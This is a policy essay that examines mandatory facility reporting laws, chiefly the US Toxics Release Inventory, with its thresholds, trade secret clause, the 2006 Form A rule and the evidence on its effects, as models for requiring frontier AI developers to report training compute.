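# Mandatory facility reporting laws as models for frontier AI compute reporting

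## What facility reporting laws are and what a compute report would contain

A facility reporting law requires operators of factories, power stations, mines or data centres to report figures for each site, such as the weight of a chemical released, the number of accidents or the electricity used. Company reports usually give one total for everything a firm owns, so readers cannot tell how much each site contributed. The best-known facility reporting law created the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public register where anyone can look up a named factory's figures. Congress passed it in 1986, after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India. In the 2020s governments also began to write reporting rules for artificial intelligence, covering the electricity data centres use, the size of computing clusters and the amount of computation used to train a model.

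A pure reporting law sets no limit on the thing reported. A factory that reports a large solvent release and has its permits in order breaks no rule. Legislators rely on publicity to discourage some of what a limit would prohibit, an approach Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil call "targeted transparency". By their count, reported in The American Prospect, the US federal government alone adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005. The results are uneven. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen US and international policies, concludes that they are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, and that the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers.

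### Four choices in every reporting law

Anyone drafting such a law has to settle who reports, above what threshold, to whom, and what the reporter may withhold.

A lot of the bargaining over reporting laws is about who must report. When Congress required nutrition labels on packaged food in 1990, it exempted fast-food outlets, restaurants and small retailers, although their food was often particularly high in harmful fats. *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) calls the result "gerrymandered transparency". The reporting party is usually obvious for a factory but not for computing, where one firm may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the chips to train a model, perhaps across several sites at once. Lawmakers could require any of the three to report, and would get different figures from each.

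A reporting threshold is the size or quantity above which the duty to report begins. A low threshold requires thousands of small operators to file reports on very little activity, while a high one misses activity that matters and gives firms a reason to split their operations to stay below it. Legislators can change the threshold later. The US Williams Act of 1968 required bidders to disclose cash offers that would change the ownership of more than 10% of a company's stock, and Congress lowered the figure to 5% two years later. Laws on AI models mostly set the threshold at an amount of training compute.

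Reporting laws also differ in who sees the figures. A regulator can keep them to itself, publish them site by site, or publish only totals for a region or an industry. For a long time, US regulators normally kept the figures to themselves. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes most such information as making "a one-way trip to Washington or state capitals", where it lay scattered in files intended for experts. Some newer laws deliberately keep reports with the regulator. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, for example, banks whose collapse could endanger the financial system report to the Federal Reserve. Publishing only totals protects individual firms but also reduces public pressure on them, because people can't see each firm's figures.

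A carve-out lets a firm keep reported information from the public or leave it out of the report altogether. Firms usually cite security or confidential business information, which the law protects because its release could harm them commercially. Carve-outs also have a political cause. In *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, Fung and colleagues draw on the political scientist James Q. Wilson to argue that the burden of disclosure falls on a few firms while the benefit is spread thinly over a large public, so the firms organise and the public mostly doesn't.

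It also matters whether readers can tell that something has been left out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed in autumn 2026 how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. But METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That arrangement was voluntary, but legislators could write the same right into a statute.

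### From publication to a firm's response

For figures on a website to have any effect, someone has to use them, and the firm has to expect that use to harm it and act in response. Fung and colleagues break this into a cycle of six steps: a disclosure rule, new information, a user's judgement of it, the user's action, the firm's reading of that action, and the firm's response. They also distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective, meaning that it achieves its aim. If shoppers use nutrition labels to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy but done little about heart disease, which the law was meant to reduce.

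Their main finding is that information works when it fits into decisions people already make. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where people see it as they choose where to eat. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and fewer people were hospitalized for food-borne illness. Labels on hazardous substances at work have had little impact by comparison, partly because workers have few other job options and little power to change their working conditions.

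For facility data, the possible users are a mixed group:

- Investors may sell shares in a firm whose figures suggest future liabilities. This does happen, but *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, describes the share price falls after early toxic release reports as very short-lived.
- Neighbours can complain, organise or sue. Michael Kraft and colleagues, in the EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), cite a survey in which over half of corporate leaders acknowledged that pressure from community activists had affected their companies' behaviour.
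- Buyers can go elsewhere, if they know which plant made the product and care.
- Regulators can use the figures in decisions they already make. US banks must disclose their mortgage lending by race, income and neighbourhood, and regulators weigh that record when a bank asks to merge. Fung and colleagues count this among the most effective systems they studied.
- The firm's own managers may learn something. The Toxics Release Inventory forced many companies to add up pollutants that they had never tracked together.

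The effect of disclosure laws on the organizations that report gets less attention than it deserves. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed the economics and psychology of these laws in *Disclosure* and concluded that disclosure often has little effect on its readers but significantly changes the behavior of those who must disclose, sometimes for the worse. Companies can respond even before the data is public. Fung and colleagues note that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures.

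Neighbours put less pressure on a facility when the harm it causes is not local. Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell suggest in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* that toxic chemicals worry the people next door, whereas greenhouse gas emissions, which warm the whole planet, may not. Similarly, a data centre's electricity demand obviously matters to people who live nearby, but the number of operations in a training run does not. A law that relies on outside pressure over that number therefore needs someone else to act on it, most likely a regulator.

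### The sceptics' case

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010) make the fullest attack on the whole approach. They survey studies of laws on loans, medical consent, contract terms and much else, and argue that mandated disclosure is bound to fail because it needs "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements by law-makers, disclosers, and disclosees". For example, if each of the six steps in the cycle above worked four times out of five, independently of the others, the whole cycle would work about one time in four.

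*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that disclosures compete with one another for readers' attention. It gives the example of a new US mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests but reaches real borrowers in a stack of at least fifty forms. The essay also argues that legislators choose disclosure over better regulation because it costs the treasury almost nothing and makes them appear to be acting, and that they respond to each failure by requiring more of it.

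Much of this criticism is persuasive about individual borrowers or patients, but it is weaker against a register of factories, which does not need millions of readers. One reporter, pension fund analyst or inspector may be enough, because reading such records is part of their job. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, makes a related reply in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, with counter-examples such as securities filings, greenhouse gas reports and bank reports to the Federal Reserve. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, another reply, separates disclosure meant to help buyers choose from disclosure meant to change sellers' behavior, and proposes different tests for each.

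Some of the criticism does apply to registers, though. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* deals specifically with environmental reporting, and concludes that neither public persuasion nor market pressure does much to change polluters' behavior. Reporting rules show most promise where they feed into other law, such as permits, enforcement or lawsuits. The worry about substitution applies equally to AI, since a government that cannot agree on limits for training runs may settle for reports about them and treat the problem as solved.

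### What a compute report could contain

Five quantities relating to computation and electricity are obvious candidates for a report. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The last column of the table is for the example worked out below.

| Quantity | Meaning | Unit | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | All the operations used to train a model | FLOP | 5.4 × 10^26 |
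| Cluster capacity | Rated speed of a set of networked chips that can work on one task | FLOP/s | 2 × 10^20 |
| IT capacity | Electrical power a site can supply to its computing equipment | MW | at least 140 |
| Total energy | Electricity used over a period, including cooling and other overheads | GWh | 363 |
| Power usage effectiveness | Total power divided by the power of the computing equipment | ratio, at best 1 | 1.2 |

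These measures are easy to confuse. Cluster capacity and IT capacity describe what a site could do, so they stay the same even if every machine is idle. Training compute and total energy build up with use. Power usage effectiveness measures only a building's energy overhead, so a site running useless work on obsolete servers can still have an excellent ratio.

A hypothetical training run, not based on any real company, uses 100,000 chips, each rated at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for 90 days (7.776 million seconds). Chips never reach their rated speed for long because they wait for data from memory and from each other, so this example assumes that the run achieves 35% of it.

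Training compute = 100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and network, the equipment draws 140 MW. With an assumed power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the whole site draws 168 MW and uses about 363 GWh over 2,160 hours.

The inputs are plausible but slightly out of date. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips in wide use in 2026, is rated at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip for 16-bit numbers and draws roughly 120 kW, or nearly 1.7 kW per chip. With those values and the other inputs unchanged, the run comes to about 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, 200 MW and 430 GWh. The same chip does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so if a report omits the number format, its compute figure could be off by a factor of two.

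Counting chips is no more reliable, because chips differ in computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it designs with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, and that together they had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, an older standard chip.

Estimating training compute from electricity use is harder still. Suppose an outsider knows only that the site in the example used 363 GWh. If they correctly estimate the overhead and the power per chip, they get 216 million chip-hours. If utilisation could be anything from 20% to 50%, the training compute lies between 3.1 and 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. This range assumes that every chip spent the whole period on one model, but real sites also serve customers and run experiments.

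Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stated that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The run in the example is more than five times that size. The figure also depends on what counts as training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that a later clarification on Twitter established that Anthropic's number includes reinforcement learning, the stage after a model's initial training on text. A law that did not define training would collect figures that nobody could compare.

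Some of this information already comes out voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute between uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a disclosure every two weeks, in chip-hours, with the shares that go to serving customers, to research that makes models more capable, and to other work. It would include the ratios used to convert between chip types and an estimate of the error rate, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen list many loopholes. Among those that worry them most are computing done outside the company's reported total and capability research filed under another heading, and they point out that neither requires an outright lie.

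## The US Toxics Release Inventory: what factories must report and what they may withhold

Congress had to settle similar questions about what to count when it designed the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, which is used to make pesticides, and killed about 4,000 people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the events that followed in the United States in its report *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007). A month after the disaster it emerged that the company's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, had leaked the same chemical at least 28 times. Eight months later the West Virginia plant leaked another 3,800 pounds of chemicals, and dozens of people went to the hospital.

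In October 1986 Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Much of the Act is about accidents. For example, plants must warn the authorities of dangerous leaks and tell local fire departments which chemicals they store. Section 313, which created the inventory, covers how much a plant releases over a whole year, mostly in normal operation.

### Who must file, and for which chemicals

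Under Section 313, a plant determines separately for each chemical whether it must report. The requirement applies only to plants in covered industries with at least ten full-time employees. Congress initially covered only manufacturing but let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) add other industries. EPA has since added metal and coal mines, power plants that burn coal or oil, hazardous waste treatment, chemical wholesalers, petroleum terminals and solvent recovery. It can also add a single site because of a chemical's toxicity, the site's location or its history of releases. In December 2021, it added 29 facilities because of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas.

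Next the plant checks how much of each listed chemical it handled during the calendar year. The reporting threshold is 25,000 pounds for a chemical it manufactures or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way, such as a cleaning solvent. Congress phased in the 25,000-pound threshold over two years, starting at 75,000 pounds for the reports due in July 1988. EPA has set far lower thresholds, often 100 pounds, for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in the body, and plants report dioxins in grams.

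These thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a plant handles, not the amount it releases. A plant that uses a million pounds of a solvent and releases none has to file, while a plant that uses 9,000 pounds and lets it all evaporate does not. A practical argument for this is that a firm can look up how much it bought but often has to work out how much escaped. EPA may change a threshold only if the reports would still cover "a substantial majority of total releases of the chemical".

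A plant above the threshold for a chemical must send a Form R to EPA and to its state by 1 July of the following year. The form gives the site's name and address, a senior official's signature vouching for its accuracy, and how many pounds of the chemical the plant released into the air, water and land. Since the reports for 1991, plants have also had to report how much they recycled, treated or burned for energy. In 2002, about 70% of sites filed three forms or fewer.

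The Act obliges EPA to put all of this in a database that anyone can use. When GAO described the process in 2007, EPA posted individual forms about three months after the deadline and a checked data set the following spring. The official figure for a release in January 2005 appeared in spring 2007. EPA cannot shorten this delay by asking for reports more often, because Congress barred it from requiring them more than once a year. Dean and Larsen's proposal would have AI companies report every two weeks.

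### Estimates and enforcement

Most of the figures in the inventory are estimates. Under section 313, a firm may use monitoring data that it already collects under other laws or, if none is readily available, "reasonable estimates of the amounts involved". The section does not require it to install a meter. In *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting* (2005), EPA defended this flexibility, arguing that firms know their own plants best, and wrote that it "believes in the good intent of the reporters". The weakness is that a plant's reported figure can fall because an engineer changed the method of calculation, even if its releases did not fall.

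Congress considered a check on these reports and ordered a study of mass balance, which means accounting for everything that enters a site, is made or used up there, and leaves. If the amounts don't balance, something is missing from the records. The federal form has never required this, but New Jersey requires its plants to account for all of each chemical they bring in or produce, whether it ends up in products, treatment, recycling or the environment. A similar check on a computing cluster would compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours the operator assigned to some purpose.

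EPA can fine firms that do not file, up to a statutory maximum of $25,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation. Its enforcement staff compare the inventory with filings under other environmental laws to find sites that reported under some rules and ignored others.

The public can also enforce this duty, because the provision reprinted in EPA's *EPCRA Section 326* (2022) lets "any person" sue an owner who fails to submit a release form. In *Atlantic States Legal Found. v. United Musical Instruments, U.S.A., Inc* (1995), a federal appeals court narrowed this right by ruling out citizen suits over violations that the firm has corrected by the day the suit begins. Within that court's territory, a firm that ignored the deadline for years can avoid a neighbour's lawsuit by submitting its forms just before the neighbour sues.

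### What a firm may keep secret

Section 322, the Act's trade secret clause, lets a firm withhold only the specific identity of a chemical. The firm must give a generic class instead, and everything else on the form stays public, including how many pounds of the chemical went into the air.

Under the text in the U.S. Code, a firm has to show all of the following:

- it has told nobody the identity except officials, employees and people bound by a confidentiality agreement, and has taken reasonable steps to protect it;
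- no other federal or state law requires disclosure;
- disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position;
- competitors could not readily discover the identity by reverse engineering.

The firm files its reasons for withholding the chemical's name with the report, and gives EPA the real name. EPA must add the chemical's health effects to the public database, even though the name stays hidden. A doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient in an emergency can get the name at once, while other health professionals must first explain in writing why they need it and promise confidentiality. State governors and congressional committees can also ask for it. Any member of the public can petition EPA to release the name, and a firm that makes a frivolous secrecy claim owes $25,000 under the Code.

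Very few firms use the clause for the inventory. EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of the Information Collection Procedure* counts six claims for reporting year 2018, six for 2019 and thirteen for 2020. If firms were still filing roughly the 90,000 forms a year that GAO counted for 2005, they made about one claim for every 10,000 forms. EPA budgets nearly $38,000 a year to store and process the claims, mostly for security.

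The low number of claims is more likely due to the chemicals the inventory covers than to the clause's strict wording. The inventory lists well-known chemicals, whose presence at a plant is seldom much of a secret. EPA stresses that the clause is much narrower than the confidentiality rules in other statutes, but the same clause governs the Act's chemical storage reports, which drew between 263 and 295 claims a year over the same period. Those reports cover a far wider range of products.

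Strict policing doesn't explain the small number of trade secret claims either. The public has filed only two petitions in the history of the programme, in 1989 and 1990, and EPA carried out no in-depth reviews of claims in the three years before its statement. Preparing a claim also takes little time. EPA assumes 9.5 hours, and the firms it consulted reported between nine minutes and four hours.

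Claims under the Act as a whole have recently risen. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a summary of an EPA notice from June, gives an expected burden of 7,021 hours a year across 55 facilities, up from 2,689 hours. If EPA still assumes 9.5 hours per claim, that implies about 740 claims a year, up from 283. EPA attributes the increase to more claims in reporting years 2023 and 2024, but the summary does not separate claims for the inventory from those for the storage reports.

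The clause that lets a firm withhold a chemical's name would be hard to copy into a law on AI. It works because the firm can hide the name and still publish the quantity. In a report on a training run, the quantity is the number of operations, which may be what the developer wants to hide.

### The short form and the 2006 rule

The bigger political fight has been over paperwork. In 2005 EPA estimated that a plant familiar with the system needed 24.6 hours to complete a Form R for an ordinary chemical and 46.3 hours for a persistent chemical. A plant filing three ordinary forms spent about $4,200 a year on staff time.

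Since 1995 EPA has offered a two-page alternative called Form A. A plant could use it for an ordinary chemical if its releases and other waste totaled no more than 500 pounds that year and it had handled no more than a million pounds. Form A names the chemical but gives no quantities, so EPA entered 250 pounds in the database, the midpoint of the possible range. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2015) gives an average of 35.71 hours for a Form R on one chemical and 21.96 hours for a Form A. The shorter form presumably still takes that long because a plant has to do many of the same calculations to find out whether it qualifies.

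The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal forms, pressed EPA to cut the burden further. EPA proposed raising the Form A limit tenfold, to 5,000 pounds, and considered collecting reports only every other year. Because the Act protected annual reporting, EPA would have had to notify Congress and wait at least twelve months before starting to write a rule to change it. No such delay applied to the Form A limit. EPA received well over 100,000 comments, of which about 30 supported the proposals. It dropped reporting every other year, but on 22 December 2006 it issued a softened version of the Form A change. Plants could now use the short form for up to 5,000 pounds of waste, as long as no more than 2,000 pounds of it were releases. For the first time, they could also use it for most persistent chemicals if they released none.

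EPA argued that little information would be lost, since the rule affected detailed reports on less than 1% of the pounds released nationally. GAO examined the effect site by site and found that facilities could stop filing more than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 detailed reports, known as Form Rs. Over 3,500 facilities would no longer have to report any quantities. Seven states, including California and New Jersey, could lose up to a third of their detailed reports.

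Both sides had their numbers right, because small releases add up to little nationally, but reports of them can be most of what a town knows about its local plant. Which measure suits compute reporting depends on the harm. Losing a quarter of the sites would be a serious defect in a register of data centre electricity use, which strains local grids. It might hardly matter in a register of training compute if those sites accounted for less than 1% of the total.

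GAO also found that EPA's own working group had rejected the wider Form A for ordinary chemicals because it would damage the data. Senior managers put the option back in mid-2006 at OMB's direction, according to GAO, though OMB objected to this account of its role. EPA had promised OMB that it would reduce paperwork by the end of the year, and the offices that relied on the data did not get to review the option. Other users included the Internal Revenue Service, which used the inventory to find companies that owed a tax on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

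EPA estimated the savings at only 3% of total reporting hours, worth about $6 million a year, or roughly $270 for each of the 22,000 reports at risk. GAO thought even this was too high, and pointed out that EPA's filing software had already cut the burden by 15% without reducing the information available to the public.

When EPA refused to reconsider, GAO suggested that Congress step in. Congress restored the earlier reporting requirements in the Omnibus Appropriations Act of 2009, according to EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*. By then the looser rule had applied to the reports for 2006 and 2007.

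### What the inventory covers now

The list of chemicals has kept growing. EPA can add a chemical by rule, and anyone may petition it to do so. EPA must answer petitions within 180 days. Most of the recent growth has come from PFAS, a large group of man-made chemicals that do not break down easily in the environment. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress itself put certain PFAS on the list and told EPA to add others automatically each year. The list included 189 PFAS for reporting year 2023 and 205 for 2025.

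In February 2026, EPA added sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate, the 206th PFAS on the inventory, with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds (EPA, 2026). Firms had to track it from 1 January 2026, and their first reports are due by 1 July 2027. In October 2024, EPA also proposed adding 16 more individual PFAS and 15 PFAS categories.

EPA has added new industries more slowly. It added natural gas processing plants in November 2021. Data centres are not a covered industry, so a commercial data centre generally does not have to file, however much diesel its backup generators burn.

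## How much of the fall in toxic releases the inventory caused

US factories reported releasing about 43% less toxic material in 1999 than in 1988, and policymakers came to regard the inventory as a great success. Bui and Mayer begin *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* with that figure, but they doubt that publicity explains the fall.

Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, put the fall at 46%, counting only chemicals and industries that were on the list throughout. Roughly four-fifths of the fall came between 1988 and 1993, when releases dropped by 37%. They fell by another 10% over the next five years and by 4% in the last year. EPA officials said the decline slowed because manufacturers had made the cheap changes first and the boom of the 1990s pushed up production. Manufacturing output rose by 48% between 1991 and 1999,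 so releases per unit of output fell much faster than total releases. However, plants generated 5% more toxic waste over the same years. They recycled and treated more of it, and released only about a tenth.

### No figures from before 1987

Nobody tracked toxic releases across the country before the inventory, so nobody knows whether they were already falling. If releases had been dropping by 3% a year anyway, they would have fallen by about 28% between 1988 and 1999, and publicity could explain at most a third of the headline 43% fall. If they had been rising, the inventory would deserve credit for more than the 43%.

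There is no control group either, because Congress applied the law to manufacturers in every state at once. Researchers also tend to discard the reports for 1987, the first year, as unreliable. Dropping that year could hide some of the law's effect, since manufacturers were promising large cuts before the public had seen any figures. To tell whether a compute register changes anything, a government would need figures from before the register opens.

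Several other things happened to the same factories at the same time:

- The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required new controls on 189 hazardous air pollutants, many of them in the inventory. Air releases made up more than half of the total, and they fell by 61%.
- The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which the inventory also covers.
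- EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut 17 common chemicals by half by 1995, and they got there a year early. The programme relied on the inventory's figures, but the Clean Air Act regulated all 17 chemicals as well.
- In 1998 EPA issued the Cluster Rule for pulp and paper mills. Gray and Shadbegian followed about 150 mills and found that their chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the 99% that EPA had predicted.

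In *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, Fraas and Egorenkov (2018) also find important cuts in air toxics at printing and paper plants after EPA published its rules for those plants.

A few plants can also change a national total substantially. According to Graham and Miller, three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to rivers and lakes. One closed, one cut production because demand was weak, and one installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with EPA.

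Most researchers have looked for cases where the rules differed: states that added their own requirements, industries that EPA added later, or a chemical whose reporting threshold changed.

### Investors

Economists have mostly used event studies to test how the stock market responds to news. They predict a share's return on a given day from its past relationship to the whole market, then attribute any difference between the actual and predicted return, called the abnormal return, to that day's news.

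EPA published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that firms in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, and that newspapers were more likely to write about firms with higher releases. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the firms whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions by more than other firms in their industry.

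This is the most direct evidence that publication lowered firms' share prices and that the lower prices led them to cut their releases. But the firms that shocked investors were probably those that first reported unusually high figures. Some of those figures were wrong, and a figure that is too high by mistake tends to come down later whether or not anyone reacts to it.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, also found a statistical problem. Every firm's figures come out on the same day, when a change in oil prices or interest rates can move many share prices together. Fifty firms are therefore not fifty independent observations, and the usual calculation overstates how certain the results are.

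Bui tested this on oil companies, comparing around 50 that reported to the inventory each year with 30 to 35 that did not. By the usual calculation, the reporting companies' shares lost about 0.7% on the first announcement day. She then treated these companies as a single portfolio and looked at 50 trading days around successive announcements. Abnormal returns were statistically significant on only four of the 50 days, and chance alone would produce two or three. On two of those four days, the shares rose. The returns of reporting and non-reporting companies were hard to tell apart.

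A small effect is hard to detect in oil shares because they move mostly with the price of crude, and OPEC raised prices on the day of the 1990 announcement. Bui's correction applies to the earlier studies, but she did not rerun them for all industries. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (Connors, Johnston and Gao, 2013) found that investors' reactions varied by industry. Investors punished chemical companies for increases but did not reward cuts. They rewarded electric utilities for cuts but did not punish increases, and they did not visibly react to pulp and paper companies. Such uneven pressure is unlikely to have caused a fall in releases across most of manufacturing.

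### Neighbours

Bui and Mayer studied whether Massachusetts house prices responded to the inventory between 1987 and 1992. They used price indexes built from repeated sales of the same homes, so that a change in the kind of house on sale would not be mistaken for a change in prices. Neither the first published release figures nor later cuts in releases had a significant effect on prices in a ZIP code. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.5% after even a large cut. The results were the same in places where many people read newspapers. Plants also did not cut releases more in communities that seemed better able to organise against them.

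Mastromonaco (2015), in *Do environmental right-to-know laws affect markets?*, found the opposite using a different design. In 2001 EPA tightened the reporting rules for lead, and existing plants appeared in the inventory for the first time. Mastromonaco compared house prices near those plants with prices elsewhere, before and after the change, and found that prices within about a mile fell by up to 11%.

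The two findings can both be true. A ZIP code can cover many square miles, so if 4% of its homes were within a mile of the plant and lost 11%, the average for the whole area would fall by only 0.4%, too little for Bui and Mayer to detect. Buyers near a newly listed plant also learned something new, that it handled lead, whereas a homeowner in 1990 learned that a familiar factory had released somewhat less than the year before. Sanders found that households revised their view of local pollution when the inventory expanded, contrary to the earlier null results, which supports the idea that new information matters. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland later studied the same expansion, in which EPA made several heavily polluting industries start reporting in 1998 and published their figures in 2000.

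Still, a fall in house prices does not necessarily put pressure on the plant. Bui and Mayer point out that its owners may not care what nearby homes are worth, and may even gain if they want cheap land to expand.

Publicity may also have changed where companies built. According to Census Bureau records, counties revealed as among the dirtiest in the country afterwards attracted fewer new plants in polluting industries and more in clean ones. The shift was strongest in rich counties and reversed in poor ones. Some of the apparent gain in rich counties may therefore have been pollution that moved elsewhere, which would not have lowered the national total.

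### Refineries, circuit boards and state targets

To find out what happened inside the plants, Bui matched refineries' inventory reports with confidential census data on what each refinery bought and made. She chose refineries because they have few ways to swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one.

Refineries did get cleaner. Their reported air releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995, while national refinery output rose by 9% from 1987 to 1995. Output also shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which should have raised releases. Between 1987 and 1992, refineries used more of three groups of toxic materials but released between 1.7% and 22% less of them. Releases to water rose by less than 3 million pounds, while air releases fell by about 42 million pounds.

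Bui then compared three groups of states. The first added nothing to the federal inventory, the second added more reporting, technical advice, education or grants, and the third set numerical goals for cutting listed chemicals statewide, ranging from 10% to 70%. She measured each refinery's annual releases in pounds per barrel of daily capacity, and the sample average was nearly 9 pounds.

Refineries in states with a numerical goal released 10 to 14 pounds less once the goal was in place. Refineries in states that had added only reporting and support were no cleaner than those in states that had added nothing. Refineries in the states with goals started out much dirtier, at 53 pounds against 32 in states without extra rules, and so had more to cut. Bui controlled for the starting level, but the estimated effect may still be too high.

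Ordinary air pollution rules also reduced toxic releases. Refineries in counties that failed national air quality standards, and so faced stricter controls on pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and soot, released 2.6 fewer pounds of toxic chemicals.

Bui concludes that the inventory most probably worked through state governments, which used the figures to justify stricter regulation. This seems right. The inventory also made state goals for cutting releases possible, even where it did not prompt them, because a state cannot promise to halve its releases until it knows how large they are.

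Reported releases from makers of printed circuit boards fell by more than 96% between 1988 and 2003, and releases per board fell from 0.03 pounds to 0.004. In *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* (2007), Bui and Helgeson attribute a significant fraction of the industry's cuts to disclosure, directly or indirectly. Part of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants closing as the industry moved to Asia, and they could not tell whether the inventory hastened any of the closures. Air and water law explains another part. Firms also cut more in states that set a numerical reduction goal, although those states generally did not penalise firms that missed it. Bui and Helgeson suggest that firms expected compulsory limits if they ignored the goal.

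The inventory seems to have interacted with federal air regulation. Li (2019), in *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities*, used the size cut-off for reporting and the 1998 expansion to compare plants that had to report with plants that did not. Regulators carried out significantly fewer regulatory activities at the plants that reported, and they did not respond to year-to-year changes in a plant's reported figures. Li interprets the two policies as complementary, since publicity replaces some of the need for regulation. The result could also mean that plants get less scrutiny just for filing, which would be a problem if the filings were wrong.

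The inventory has been useful for studying the effects of other laws. Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, used its figures to show that plants regulated under the Clean Air Act more than doubled their releases to water, and that some of the air pollution moved to their owners' other plants. Without site-by-site reports on air, water and land, the regulation would have looked like a simple success.

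### Pounds and health risk

The headline figure adds up pounds of different chemicals, but a pound of one can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A plant that stops releasing 100,000 pounds of a mild solvent falls much further in a ranking by weight than one that stops releasing 50 pounds of mercury.

Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, tested whether this distorted what firms did. They compared states that only passed on the raw figures for their own plants with states that turned the figures into reports and analysis. Passing on the raw data lowered the pounds released but had little effect on health risks, which fell significantly in states that processed the data. Bae and colleagues call the simple release of data ineffective, and in some instances counterproductive. A plausible explanation is that firms responded to whatever number people could easily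 compare, which in a raw table is weight.

The trend in refineries' toxic releases depends on how they are measured. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* (Bui 2012) found large falls between 1988 and 2003 both in pounds and in releases weighted by toxicity, but the two measures followed substantially different paths.

Graham and Miller report that national releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, more than twice as fast as releases overall. Among these chemicals, releases of dichloromethane fell by 40%, while those of styrene rose by 26% and formaldehyde by 22%.

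Groups outside government can also process the data. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that combined the inventory with other data. Most of the data had been public for years, but Scorecard let people look up polluters by ZIP code, rank them by toxicity and send a ready-written fax to the company's president. The site cost about $450,000 to set up. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' trade association warned member companies that they would have to cut their releases further.

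### Reductions that happened only on paper

The reporting threshold is one reason that reported releases fell by more than actual releases. A plant might use 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent one year and release 6,000 of them, then use 9,900 pounds the next year and release 5,800. Because its use is now below the 10,000-pound threshold, the plant files no report, and the inventory total falls by 6,000 pounds even though the plant's releases fell by only 200.

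Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may come from plants that stopped having to report. After allowing for the reporting threshold, Bennear found that rankings that sorted plants into four groups by performance were wrong up to 45% of the time. If the full 40% applied nationally, which nobody has shown, the headline fall of 43% would shrink to about 26%.

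The inventory leaves out many plants because those with fewer than ten full-time employees do not have to report. In 2002, this exempted 415 of the 936 US circuit board makers. Leaving them out may not change the total much. Inspectors in Minnesota found many firms that had illegally failed to report, but these tended to be smaller polluters.

A second cause is that plants may estimate their releases. According to the Sierra Club (2023), an environmental group, plants can choose among four methods, and the one they use most relies most heavily on assumptions and judgement. Pulp and paper mills have long used industry averages from a handbook. *Sara 313 Reporting* (1999), a conference paper for that industry, warns that these averages change as new data arrive, so a mill's reported trend may have little to do with what the mill did.

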